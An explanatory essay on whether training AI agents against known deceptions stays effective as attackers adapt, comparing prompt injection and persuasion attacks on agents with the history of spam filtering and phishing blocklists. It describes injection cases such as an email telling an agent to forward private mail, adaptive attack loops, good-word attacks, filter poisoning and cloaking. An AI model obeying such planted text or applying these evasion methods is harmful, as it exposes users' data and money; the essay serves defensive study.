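# Does training AI agents against known deceptions keep working as attackers adapt?

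## What it means for an agent's resistance to deception to last

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf through tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. It reads material written by strangers, who can try to deceive it. Developers respond by training agents on examples of known deceptions, and attackers then change their methods. Makers of spam filters and phishing detectors have long faced the same problem, but it matters more when the software that reads a message can also send files or money.

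Suppose a developer trains an agent that manages a company inbox on three kinds of phishing message: notices from forged senders such as a bank, demands for payment before a deadline, and offers of a reward. Training continues until the agent reports nearly all of them. Then a fourth kind arrives. It appears to come from a contractor on a current project, mentions work the user really is doing, and asks for an access key as the next routine step, without any threat or promise. The agent may refuse because it has learned to withhold credentials from anyone whose entitlement to them it cannot confirm, or it may hand over the key because it has only learned to recognize fake banks, deadlines and prizes. Before this message arrived, both kinds of agent would have earned the same score.

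### Planted commands and persuasion

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in material an agent will read, to try to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. A user asks Gemini, Google's model, to summarise unread mail, and one email contains a command to forward private messages to the attacker. If the attack works, the agent forwards them. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models against such attacks, divides what an agent reads into trusted inputs, such as the user's command, and untrusted ones, such as an unknown website or a random email. The agent should obey only the trusted inputs and use the rest as information. This is hard because both usually reach the model as one stream of text, and prompt injection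 exploits that.

A persuasion attack is a deceptive request that relies on false identity, trust or pressure, without posing as a system command. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tests email agents against such attacks, excluding messages that tell the agent to override its instructions or that imitate system directives. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the lures into five types: a trusted identity, urgency, social proof, a reward, and an extra step that blends into the task at hand. The contractor's message belongs to the last type. Wu and colleagues tested five open-source web agents on web pages containing such lures, and the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

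The two categories overlap. Boots (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* that a message that falsely claims the user's approval and tells the agent to proceed fits both. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and describes an email about a company restructuring that worked in half of the tests.

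The distinction between planted commands and persuasive messages still matters for training. A planted command can be recognised as an instruction where only information belongs, and Chen and colleagues define their problem so that the agent is told which inputs to trust. A persuasive message can make that label wrong, because they count an email from someone the user knows as trusted, and the contractor is pretending to be someone the user knows. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. According to Boots, the agent has to check separately who is asking, what evidence supports the claim, and whether the user has permitted the action. In an experiment with a small model, a sender who cited an earlier, limited agreement raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%, although the permissions had not changed.

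Whether agents deceive their own developers is a different question, about an agent's own conduct and not its exposure to outsiders.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The developer collects attacks, runs the model on them, rewards correct behaviour and repeats, ideally with fresh attacks on each new version. Researchers first developed this method for image classifiers, where it has a standard formula. With agents, deciding what to reward takes care, because an agent that rejected every email would never fall for a malicious one but would be useless. Rejecting legitimate requests is called over-refusal. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the agent for finishing the user's task and penalising it for carrying out the attacker's, so an agent that does nothing gets no reward.

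Google DeepMind applied these steps to a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues generated a wide range of conversations with different tools and kinds of private data, then ran automated attacks to find injections that worked in those conversations. For each successful injection, they produced a response that ignored the planted command and finished the user's request, and they trained the model on these pairs. They also used reinforcement learning on attacks.

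A developer has two reasons to expect some of this resistance to carry over to attacks outside the collection. First, if the wording, the tool and the stolen data keep changing while the right response stays the same, the model does better by learning the general rule than by memorising particular phrases. Second, the developer can train on the strongest attacks it can produce, which Chen and colleagues recommend so that the model can withstand stronger ones it has never seen.

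The opposing worry is that an agent may learn a shortcut that fits the training attacks as well as the rule does. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of an automated attacker, states that attack datasets have limited size, so models quickly overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to adversaries who adapt. Performance on the training attacks cannot show which of the two an agent has learned, so finding out depends on the choice of test.

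### Success rates, fixed sets and adaptive attackers

Resistance to deception is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. These two shares can differ widely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. A developer could truthfully report either number. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, and their average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Someone who sends phishing email can usually try again, so for an email agent the success rate over repeated tries is often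 more informative.

A claim that resistance lasts also needs a definition of success. Tan and colleagues score detection and compliance separately. An agent detects a phishing message if it reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from it, and complies if it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. Some agents in their test often failed to detect messages but complied much less often. A developer who measured only detection would overstate the danger from those agents, though an agent that misses the deception has little margin for error.

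A fixed attack set is collected in advance and does not change in response to the defender. An adaptive attacker studies the finished defence and changes the attack until it works or the budget runs out. *AutoDojo* (2026) observes that most published defences against prompt injection are tested only on the handwritten attacks that come with public benchmarks, so their scores measure robustness to a "frozen" attack. In the *AutoDojo* experiments, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. Once the attacks adapted, four of the five let attacks through, while the fifth still held.

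The CAISI staff saw a similar jump with a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest attack that red-teamers built for that model succeeded 81% of the time on user tasks they had not used while developing the attack.

### Four grades of novelty

A developer who says that an agent resists "new" attacks could mean any of four things.

The mildest test uses a new example from a known attack family, which is a group of attacks that share one underlying trick, however they are worded. For the email agent, this would be another forged bank notice with a different bank and amount. Passing shows that the agent has not simply memorised messages.

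A deception from a new family, such as the contractor's message, is a harder test. An agent's resistance to one family can be a poor predictor of its resistance to the next. Mou and colleagues found that GPT-5 carried out the attacker's task 1.18% of the time under a style of injection familiar from earlier benchmarks, and 59.14% of the time under another style in the same test.

A new attacker optimising against the finished model may use attacks from an old family, a new one or a mixture. This attacker gets feedback and keeps the messages that work on this agent, whereas the tester in a new-family test picks messages that seem different from the old families.

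In the last grade of test, the developer leaves the agent unchanged and tests it months later on whatever attackers are then sending. Legitimate mail may also have changed by then, which is part of what classifier researchers call concept drift. No laboratory can fully imitate these conditions in advance, and tests on archived mail show only how new agents handle old mail. For example, the first six agents that Tan and colleagues tried caught every phishing email drawn from public collections, several of which date from 2005 to 2008. That result leaves open how today's agent will handle next year's mail.

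An agent can meet a higher grade without meeting every lower one. For example, it might resist twenty tries by a clumsy adaptive attacker but fall for a skilled human's first attempt at a new family of deception.

The email agent could do well on new examples and badly against an optimising attacker. Suppose the developer sets aside 1,000 messages from the three known families and the agent complies with ten of them, a success rate of 1% per message. An attacker then signs up for the same product and tests drafts on that private copy. The agent reports the drafts with deadlines, so the attacker removes the deadlines. It also reports messages that claim to come from a bank, so the attacker poses as a colleague instead. When a draft that mentions an ongoing project gets a reply, the attacker builds on it until the agent gives up the key. The agent is the same in both tests. The 1% rate was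 accurate for the developer's messages, but the people who wrote them had never seen how this agent responds.

Tan and colleagues automated that loop. A language model edits the instructions for writing phishing emails, one change at a time, and keeps an edit only if the target agent then does worse. This tuning raised Qwen3.7-Plus's score on a combined measure of missed and obeyed messages, where higher is worse, from 0.12 to 0.95. Four of the six agents did substantially worse, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed comparatively stable, so a large decline is not inevitable, at least against this attacker and this budget.

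The same pattern appeared in Gemini 2.5, which had been through adversarial training. Shi and colleagues first replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. They then ran automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 directly, and the best injection stole the target data in 53.6% of test conversations that used email. With a calendar tool, which they had kept out of the training data, the figure was 94.6%. The comparison is not quite like for like, because 18% is an average over many old injections and the later figures are for the single best one the search found, though a real attacker would also send the best one. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

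### Three claims about what training achieves

Lasting robustness is a low, but not necessarily zero, attack success rate that persists against new attackers, at a stated attacker budget and over a stated time. OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. All 13 would fail a standard of zero, even though they differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

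Arguments about adversarial training often run three claims together.

The weakest claim is that training helps at all. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), in which attacker and defender models take turns improving, supports it well. The final attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original defender and still succeeded 49.82% of the time against the trained one.

A stronger claim is that training helps against new attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) tested this by exposing a trained defender to two sets of attacks that adapt to the defence, with no retraining in between. The attacks succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model trained on a fixed attack template. But Chen and colleagues found that a stronger attacker with 800 tries per task succeeded 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against their own newly trained model. The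 set-ups differ, so the two studies' figures are not strictly comparable, but they vary enough to make "robust to adaptive attacks" nearly meaningless unless a report specifies the attacker and how many tries it gets.

The strongest claim is that training against known deceptions keeps helping without further training, which a test on the day of release cannot establish. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and in a fresh red-teaming exercise on scenarios held out of training, attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new attacks, although GPT-Red was also the attacker in the exercise. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because OpenAI has trained every production model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from progressively stronger versions of its attacker, so the improvement from version to version came with repeated retraining.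 Users may be just as safe if a developer keeps retraining quickly enough, but their safety then depends on the retraining continuing. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

Attackers also benefit from progress in AI. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), groups of agents shared notes as they searched for injections, and the strongest configurations still succeeded against the most robust models. The results suggest that highly capable models are especially good at searching together this way. If so, an unchanged agent will face stronger attacks as new models come out, even if no human attacker thinks of a new trick.

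## Spam filters and the spammers who answered them

Developers have been training spam filters on known spam since the late 1990s, and spammers have been adapting for just as long. Individual filters have usually become less effective soon after release, but filtering as a whole has stayed useful because providers kept retraining their filters and had some lasting advantages over spammers.

### From keywords to word statistics

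MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes early filters that looked for terms such as "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe", assuming that only spam contained them. Some legitimate messages contained them too, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that checking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in one collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of legitimate messages (false positives). The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives.

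Graham then wrote a program to find the words that indicated spam or legitimate mail. It counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. For each new message, it combined the fifteen probabilities furthest from 0.5 and flagged the message if the result exceeded 0.9. On Graham's own mail, this filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives. Graham's 2002 essay made the idea popular, but it was not entirely new. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) credits two papers from 1998.

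Misspelling did not help spammers much against a filter like this. Once a few messages containing "V1agra" are in the spam collection, the odd spelling counts as stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because legitimate senders almost never use it. Someone maintaining keyword rules would have had to add each variant by hand. Graham expected spammers would have to make their messages resemble each recipient's ordinary mail, which would leave little room for a sales pitch.

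### How harmless words outvote a sales pitch

Graham's filter is a version of naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. A word's score is the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail:

score(word) = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The filter gives positive scores to words typical of spam and negative scores to words typical of legitimate mail. It adds the scores of the words in a message to a starting value that reflects how common spam is overall, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is "naive" because it ignores connections between words, so a harmless word lowers the total even when it has nothing to do with the rest of the text.

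This example uses Graham's published probabilities. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the starting value is zero. Graham's cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to a threshold of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A spam message contains three telling words: "madam" (+4.6), "promotion" (+4.6) and "valuable" (+1.5). The filter blocks it because its total is 10.7, or odds of about 46,000 to 1 that it is spam.

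The spammer then adds three harmless words at the end. "Describe" (−4.6) lowers the total to 6.1, "shortest" (−3.0) to 3.1, and "sorry" (−2.4) to 0.7. The odds that the message is spam are now only about 2 to 1, so it gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

A spam message once got past Graham's filter because it happened to mention several programming languages and the name of a friend, all common in his mail. For most other people those words would have been neutral. Graham therefore recommended training each user's filter on their own mail, so that spammers could not find one set of words that worked on everyone.

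### Good-word attacks and retraining

Many filters are shared, however, because most users label too few messages to train their own. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get past a shared filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both add up word scores, but maximum entropy training sets the scores to separate spam from legitimate mail as accurately as possible.

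Spammers who picked words without testing them had mixed success. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers already padded their mail with them. Common English words helped, but a spammer usually needed more than 1,000 of them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better.

A spammer with an account on the service could also send test messages to it. In Lowd and Meek's procedure, the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes words until two versions differ by a single word, with one blocked and the other accepted. The spammer then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the blocked version, which is just past the filter's threshold, and counts a word as good if adding it gets the message through. A longer procedure also finds the strongest of the good words.

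The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unmodified mail, so a developer comparing the two on such mail would have chosen it. But it was much easier to fool once the spammer could test messages, because it gave some words very large scores, and a spammer who found those words needed only a few of them to get past the filter.

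The words found by testing made naive Bayes block 63% to 87% less spam, and maximum entropy more than 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages in which the spam carried added words, and gave those messages extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

This is strong evidence that retraining repairs a known weakness, but the test was easy because the spammer drew from the same 1,000-word list before and after retraining and never searched for new words that would beat the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek call frequent retraining the only remedy they know, and say they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

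Retraining also gives attackers a way to corrupt the filter. If a filter learns from incoming spam, a sender can fill spam with ordinary words until the filter treats them as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which a filter corrupted this way produced more false positives. Nelson's experiments on SpamBayes, a statistical filter, showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable, though one of two defences reduced the damage significantly.

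### Filtering as a game

Retraining a filter responds to an attack that has already happened. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) asked whether a filter could instead prepare for the spammer's next move. Existing methods for coping with changing data did not account for changes that depend on the classifier itself. Spam changes partly because filters block it, a kind of change called adversarial drift. Dalvi and colleagues modelled it as a game between a filter and a spammer.

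The filter chooses which features of a message to measure, then labels the message as spam or legitimate. Measuring a feature can take resources, but for email the amount is negligible. In the experiments, the filter earned 1 point for a correct label and lost 1 point for letting a spam message through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the experiment.

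The spammer can alter only spam. Each spam message that gets through earns 20 points, but each change carries a penalty, since a spammer will not edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells anything. If each added word subtracts 1 point, the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss.

The spammer's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's total below the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than the payoff. In the earlier example, the total had to fall by at least 8.5, from 10.7 to 2.2. Adding the three words lowered it by 10.0 at a cost of 3 points, well below the gain of 20.

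The filter can anticipate this. When it receives a message x′, it considers both how often spammers write x′ and how often they would write something else and disguise it as x′:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original spam x that the spammer would send as x′

If a harmless-looking message matches what disguised spam would look like, the probability that it is spam goes up, and the filter is more likely to block it.

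Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the 10-point penalty for blocking legitimate mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer added words, ordinary naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the adapted filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for ordinary naive Bayes.

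The adapted filter did well partly because its model of the spammer was correct. Each side knew the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer knew every word score but did not suspect that the filter had adapted. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that attackers have perfect knowledge of the classifier. They study how attackers can learn enough about it by sending queries.

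Dalvi and colleagues also tested repeated rounds in which the spammer and the filter adapted to each other. To simplify the problem, they had the spammer treat each new filter as ordinary naive Bayes. The adapted filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but its score kept alternating between two values. The spammer would add the most innocent words, which then became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then switched to other words. Once the original words had disappeared from spam, the retrained filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. A filter that trains only on the latest attacks can therefore become vulnerable again to old ones.

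In some later models, the defender commits to a filter first, which is realistic because spammers can't probe a filter until a provider deploys it. The defender assumes the attacker will study the filter and make the best reply, and chooses the filter that will do best after that reply, even if another would be more accurate on unaltered mail.

This approach raises doubts about some common design choices. Developers often simplify a filter by removing words that add little accuracy, but a spammer may then be able to replace a word the filter scores with a similar one it ignores. Models of this type also suggest that choosing at random among several classifiers tends to help against targeted attacks, but usually not against indiscriminate ones.

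Dritsoula et al. (2017) study a related game in which the attacker weighs the benefits of an attack against the risk of detection, and the defender weighs detection against false alarms. They give an efficient way to compute every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

### Spam in pictures

A model of this kind covers only the moves its designers thought of, and spammers can make others. In the mid-2000s, many put the sales pitch in a picture and surrounded it with harmless text, so a word-counting filter had nothing suspicious to count. Internet News' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006) cites the security company IronPort's finding that image spam grew from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 12% in June 2006.

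Reading the text inside each picture took too much computing power for mail servers at the time, so providers looked for other signs of spam. They first blocked pictures that a message loaded from the web, so spammers put the pictures inside the message. When providers compared those pictures with known spam images, spammers varied each copy slightly or cut the picture into pieces that came together only on the recipient's screen.

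### Which tricks died out

Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied this kind of change systematically in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that runs hundreds of tests on a message and adds up the scores. Each test detects a particular trick, so running them on archived spam shows how common each trick was from month to month.

Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study in *Spam Construction Trends* and reported the original totals. Of Pu and Webb's 495 tests, 48% showed extinction, meaning the trick dwindled to almost nothing. Another 13% showed co-existence, where spammers kept using the trick although filters could detect it. The other 39% had mixed or erratic histories. In their own collection of 169,274 spam messages, Irwin and Friedman found 51% extinction and 31% co-existence. The two sets are only loosely comparable,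 because Pu and Webb did not publish their sorting method, and Irwin and Friedman's extinct group includes tricks that were consistently absent.

Pu and Webb thought that effective filtering had ended some tricks, such as hiding words behind web-page formatting code. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, checked this against the dates when SpamAssassin added new rules. SpamAssassin first added rules against the formatting trick in 2004, and Guerra and colleagues judge that the timing supports Pu and Webb. But the trick had begun to decline at the end of 2003, so other filters probably contributed.

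Hotmail's experience suggests why some tricks lasted longer than others. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as numerical codes. This was easy to detect, since legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters, and by 2004 the trick had vanished. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible comments rose from 7% to 15%. Spammers could do this in many ways, and filters had trouble catching them all.

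Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Subject lines written entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to detect them. Subject lines with illegal characters rose from 1% of spam to 5%.

Five of the ten tricks that Guerra and colleagues list as persisting involve the greeting that a sending computer gives the receiving server. Spammers were sending much of their mail through infected home computers, and an odd greeting may have been harder to fix on those machines than a subject line. Guerra and colleagues also suggest that some spammers kept using old software.

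New rules tended to lose their value quickly. The SpamAssassin release of January 2007, the best of the six, recognised more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006 but less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007. However, Mason (2005) argued in *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* that very successful rules can last a long time even after publication, using the example of a rule that matched 17% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail.

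Old spam did not disappear either. In 2010, the newest filter release was the best on about 60% of spam, and older releases were better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues conclude that filters face many spammers at different stages of development, so a filter updated to catch new tricks may start missing old ones. They suggest combining old and new filters, which might also help with the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found.

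### Spam written by language models

Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a spammer could hide a list of good words by having a language model turn it into sentences. Modern language models can do this and also rewrite the whole message. When researchers had one reword spam, SpamAssassin classified up to 73.7% of it as legitimate. The rewording cost 0.17 cents per email. Replacing words using a dictionary worked at most 0.4% of the time.

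In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimate that by April 2025 language models had generated at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which an attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier. They analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails detected by the security company Barracuda. Nobody can be sure whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so they calibrated their detection methods on emails that predate ChatGPT and were almost certainly written by people.

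The emails written by language models were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that spammers appear to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences and attract the most clicks. This resembles Lowd and Meek's search for good words, except that the spammer can vary whole messages.

The study included only messages that Barracuda had detected, so the 51% figure does not measure how much spam got through or show that filters are failing. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Shein (2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, is not worried about machine-written spam as long as it remains text.

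### Why filters stayed useful

In 2002 Jeremy Bowers predicted that statistical filters would eventually collapse and leave everyone buried in spam. Four years later, in *The War On Spam*, he admitted that he had been wrong and suggested that spammers were no longer clever enough to attack the filters. By 2007 as much as 80% of email was spam, but only a small fraction of it reached users. Spammers had found ways around every kind of filter, so the filters' success must have depended on more than the quality of their original training.

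User reports gave providers a steady supply of correctly labelled messages. Graham had proposed a second delete button, for spam, so that each deletion would help train the filter. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail from 20 people and left it unchanged for many months. As spammers adapted, the company recruited more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers, who labelled messages every day. When a new trick appeared, some volunteers would soon receive and report it.

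Providers used those reports to retrain their filters constantly. Filters trained on recent spam performed much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old. At Hotmail, spammers adapted within a week of deployment to some techniques that had worked well on years of archived mail. Providers could keep up partly because training a new filter on more than a million messages took only about an hour.

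Providers also used evidence that spammers found harder to change than words. Nick Feamster of Georgia Tech argued in 2006 that content filters were "fighting a losing battle" because changing a message is easier than building a filter. He proposed looking at how spam travels through the network. Providers already blocked internet addresses with a record of sending spam, but spammers responded by renting infected computers and moving between addresses.

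Authentication systems let a receiving server check whether a message really came from the domain it named. They could not show that the sender was honest. When one of them, SenderID, first appeared, spammers registered their own domains and used it more than legitimate senders did. But authentication made it harder to impersonate reputable senders, and it let providers build a reputation for each domain.

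Spammers also had to send enormous numbers of messages because so few people responded. Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. This volume gave filters many copies to learn from, and the low response rate meant that even a modest fall in responses could make a campaign unprofitable.

Volume also determined how much testing was worthwhile. Lowd and Meek reckon that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million through, but that even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Language models make varied messages cheaper to write, but rewording each of a million messages at 0.17 cents would still cost $1,700, or more than $100 for each of Graham's 15 responses. At that price a spammer would do better to send each version many times, which again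 gives filters copies to match, but this protection weakens as models get cheaper.

Finally, providers could tolerate missing some spam, because each missed message usually wasted only a moment of the recipient's time. A phishing message can do far more damage, and its sender may need only one reply.

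## Phishing detection and attackers who change faster than the lists

Large phishing attacks usually combine a message containing a link with a web page that imitates a company's site and collects whatever the victim types. Defenders can look for signs of fraud in the message, the link or the page. How long a defence lasts depends largely on how easily attackers can replace the part it examines, and a web address is very easy to replace.

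### How phishing defences work

A blocklist is a list of addresses known to host phishing pages. Browsers check each address a user visits against the list and show a warning instead of the page if it matches. Blocklist operators collect suspicious addresses from users, companies and spam filters. They usually scan each page automatically before listing it, because a mistaken entry would block visitors from a legitimate site. A blocklist therefore covers only pages that somebody has already found and checked.

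A classifier can flag a page that nobody has reported. Some classifiers examine the link for clues such as a bank's name in an address the bank does not own. Attackers often leave such clues out. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, found nothing deceptive in 29% of phishing addresses, and in another 35% only the text after the domain name was deceptive. Other classifiers examine the page itself, including the image and script files reused by phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building these sites. Attackers can get around this by loading the files from elsewhere, often from the real company's site.

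Visual detectors store the logos and login pages of well-known brands. If a new page looks like a bank's login page but the bank does not own the address, the detector flags it. This is harder to get around, because a page that no longer resembles the bank will fool fewer of its customers. But a visual detector protects only the brands in its collection, and it works only if it receives the same page as the victim.

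Many phishing sites evade detection by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page or an error message to any visitor that seems to be a scanner. Cloaking can defeat visual detectors and page classifiers and keep a site off blocklists.

Email classifiers examine a message before the user clicks anything. They check its wording, links and headers, which include the sender's address and authentication results.

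### How long blocklisting takes

*PhishFarm* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2019) tested blocklists using 2,380 harmless imitations of PayPal's site, made with PayPal's permission. The researchers put them at new addresses and reported them to ten anti-phishing organisations. Some sites were open to every visitor, and others used cloaking copied from real phishing kits. Doupé, one of the researchers, gives the results of the main 2018 experiments in the talk *Wild Wild Phish*. Browsers blocked 49.4% of the open sites, after an average of 126 minutes, but only 23.0% of the cloaked sites, after an average of 238 minutes.

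In a second study, *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues launched 2,862 more sites over nine months and usually reported each one to several organisations at once. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind Chrome, Safari and Firefox, covered 92.9% of the uncloaked sites on desktop computers, typically within an hour. When sites used common evasion techniques, listing took up to 2 hours 58 minutes on average and was up to 19% less likely. Google's list included none of the sites that showed the phishing page only to visitors who behaved like people.

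Coverage also changed from month to month. In September 2019, Google's coverage of uncloaked sites dropped to 64.8%, then recovered. Oest and colleagues traced the drop largely to a fault in PayPal's scanning system, which PayPal then fixed. A single round of testing in May or December would have missed the drop.

Blocklisting one phishing page gave little protection against later pages on the same domain. When the researchers put new phishing pages on domains they had already used, only 4.3% of the new addresses were on a blocklist from the start. Operators have good reason not to block whole domains, since attackers often hide phishing pages on legitimate sites they have broken into. But this means that a blocklist, much like an agent that has memorised its training examples, stops exact repeats and can be evaded with a small change.

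In one comparison, Google listed 20.4% of sites when the researchers sent only the address, and 90.7% when they used a reporting tool that can include evidence such as a screenshot. However, the median delay before listing rose from 38 minutes to more than ten hours.

### Victims who arrive before the warning

These delays are counted from when the researchers reported a site, but in a real attack somebody has to notice the site first. *Sunrise to Sunset*, by Oest and colleagues, measured the whole sequence with help from a large financial company that phishers often imitate. Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's site, so its servers receive a request whenever someone opens one of those pages. The researchers used these requests to study visits to 404,628 phishing addresses over a year ending in September 2019. The method covered about 39% of the known phishing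 hosts that imitated the company.

The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last, and was detected almost nine hours after the first victim. By then, about 63% of the victims had visited the page, counting only customers whose accounts attackers later accessed or used for fraud.

Browser warnings worked well once they appeared. An hour after detection, phishing was 72% as effective against users of protected browsers as it had been just before detection. That fell to 44% after two hours and less than 10% after seven. Most of the harm therefore came from delays in discovering sites. User reports, which greatly improved spam filters, often came too late to help. On average, the first recipient reported a campaign 9.6 hours after its first email.

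A few campaigns did most of the damage. The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the visits from known customers, and the largest ran for 259 days. When the researchers reported addresses from such campaigns, the attackers had moved to new addresses on the same servers by the time blocklists included the old ones. Faster blocklisting would have shortened each page's life but not necessarily ended the campaign.

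The company had some time to limit the damage, because fraud occurred an average of 5.2 days after a victim visited a phishing page. In that time, it could secure the accounts of customers it knew had opened one. But an AI agent authorized to make payments might lose the money immediately.

These figures are from 2018 and 2019, and blocklists may be faster now. *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*, from the industry group APWG, proposes measuring the delays continuously.

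### Phishing emails reworded by language models

Attackers used to find it harder to rewrite a convincing email than to change an address. Language models have made rewriting easy, and phishing detectors have trouble with reworded mail, much as SpamAssassin did. In *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025), every detector tested did worse after a language model had reworded the phishing emails.

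In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ten detectors on phishing written by people and by language models. They scored the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When most mail is legitimate, a detector that labels everything legitimate gets a high accuracy but not a high MCC. Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written phishing. The table shows four of them.

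| Detector | MCC, written by people | MCC, written by language models |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The two sets of emails came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues also ran comparisons that changed only the model or only the rewriting method. SecureNet scored 0.64 on phishing written by Llama, 0.35 on phishing by GPT-5.4 and 0.19 on phishing by Claude, all produced with the same procedure. ScamLLM scored 0.57 against one rewriting method and 0.01 against another. A developer who tested SecureNet only on emails from Llama would have greatly overestimated how well it detects phishing from the other two models.

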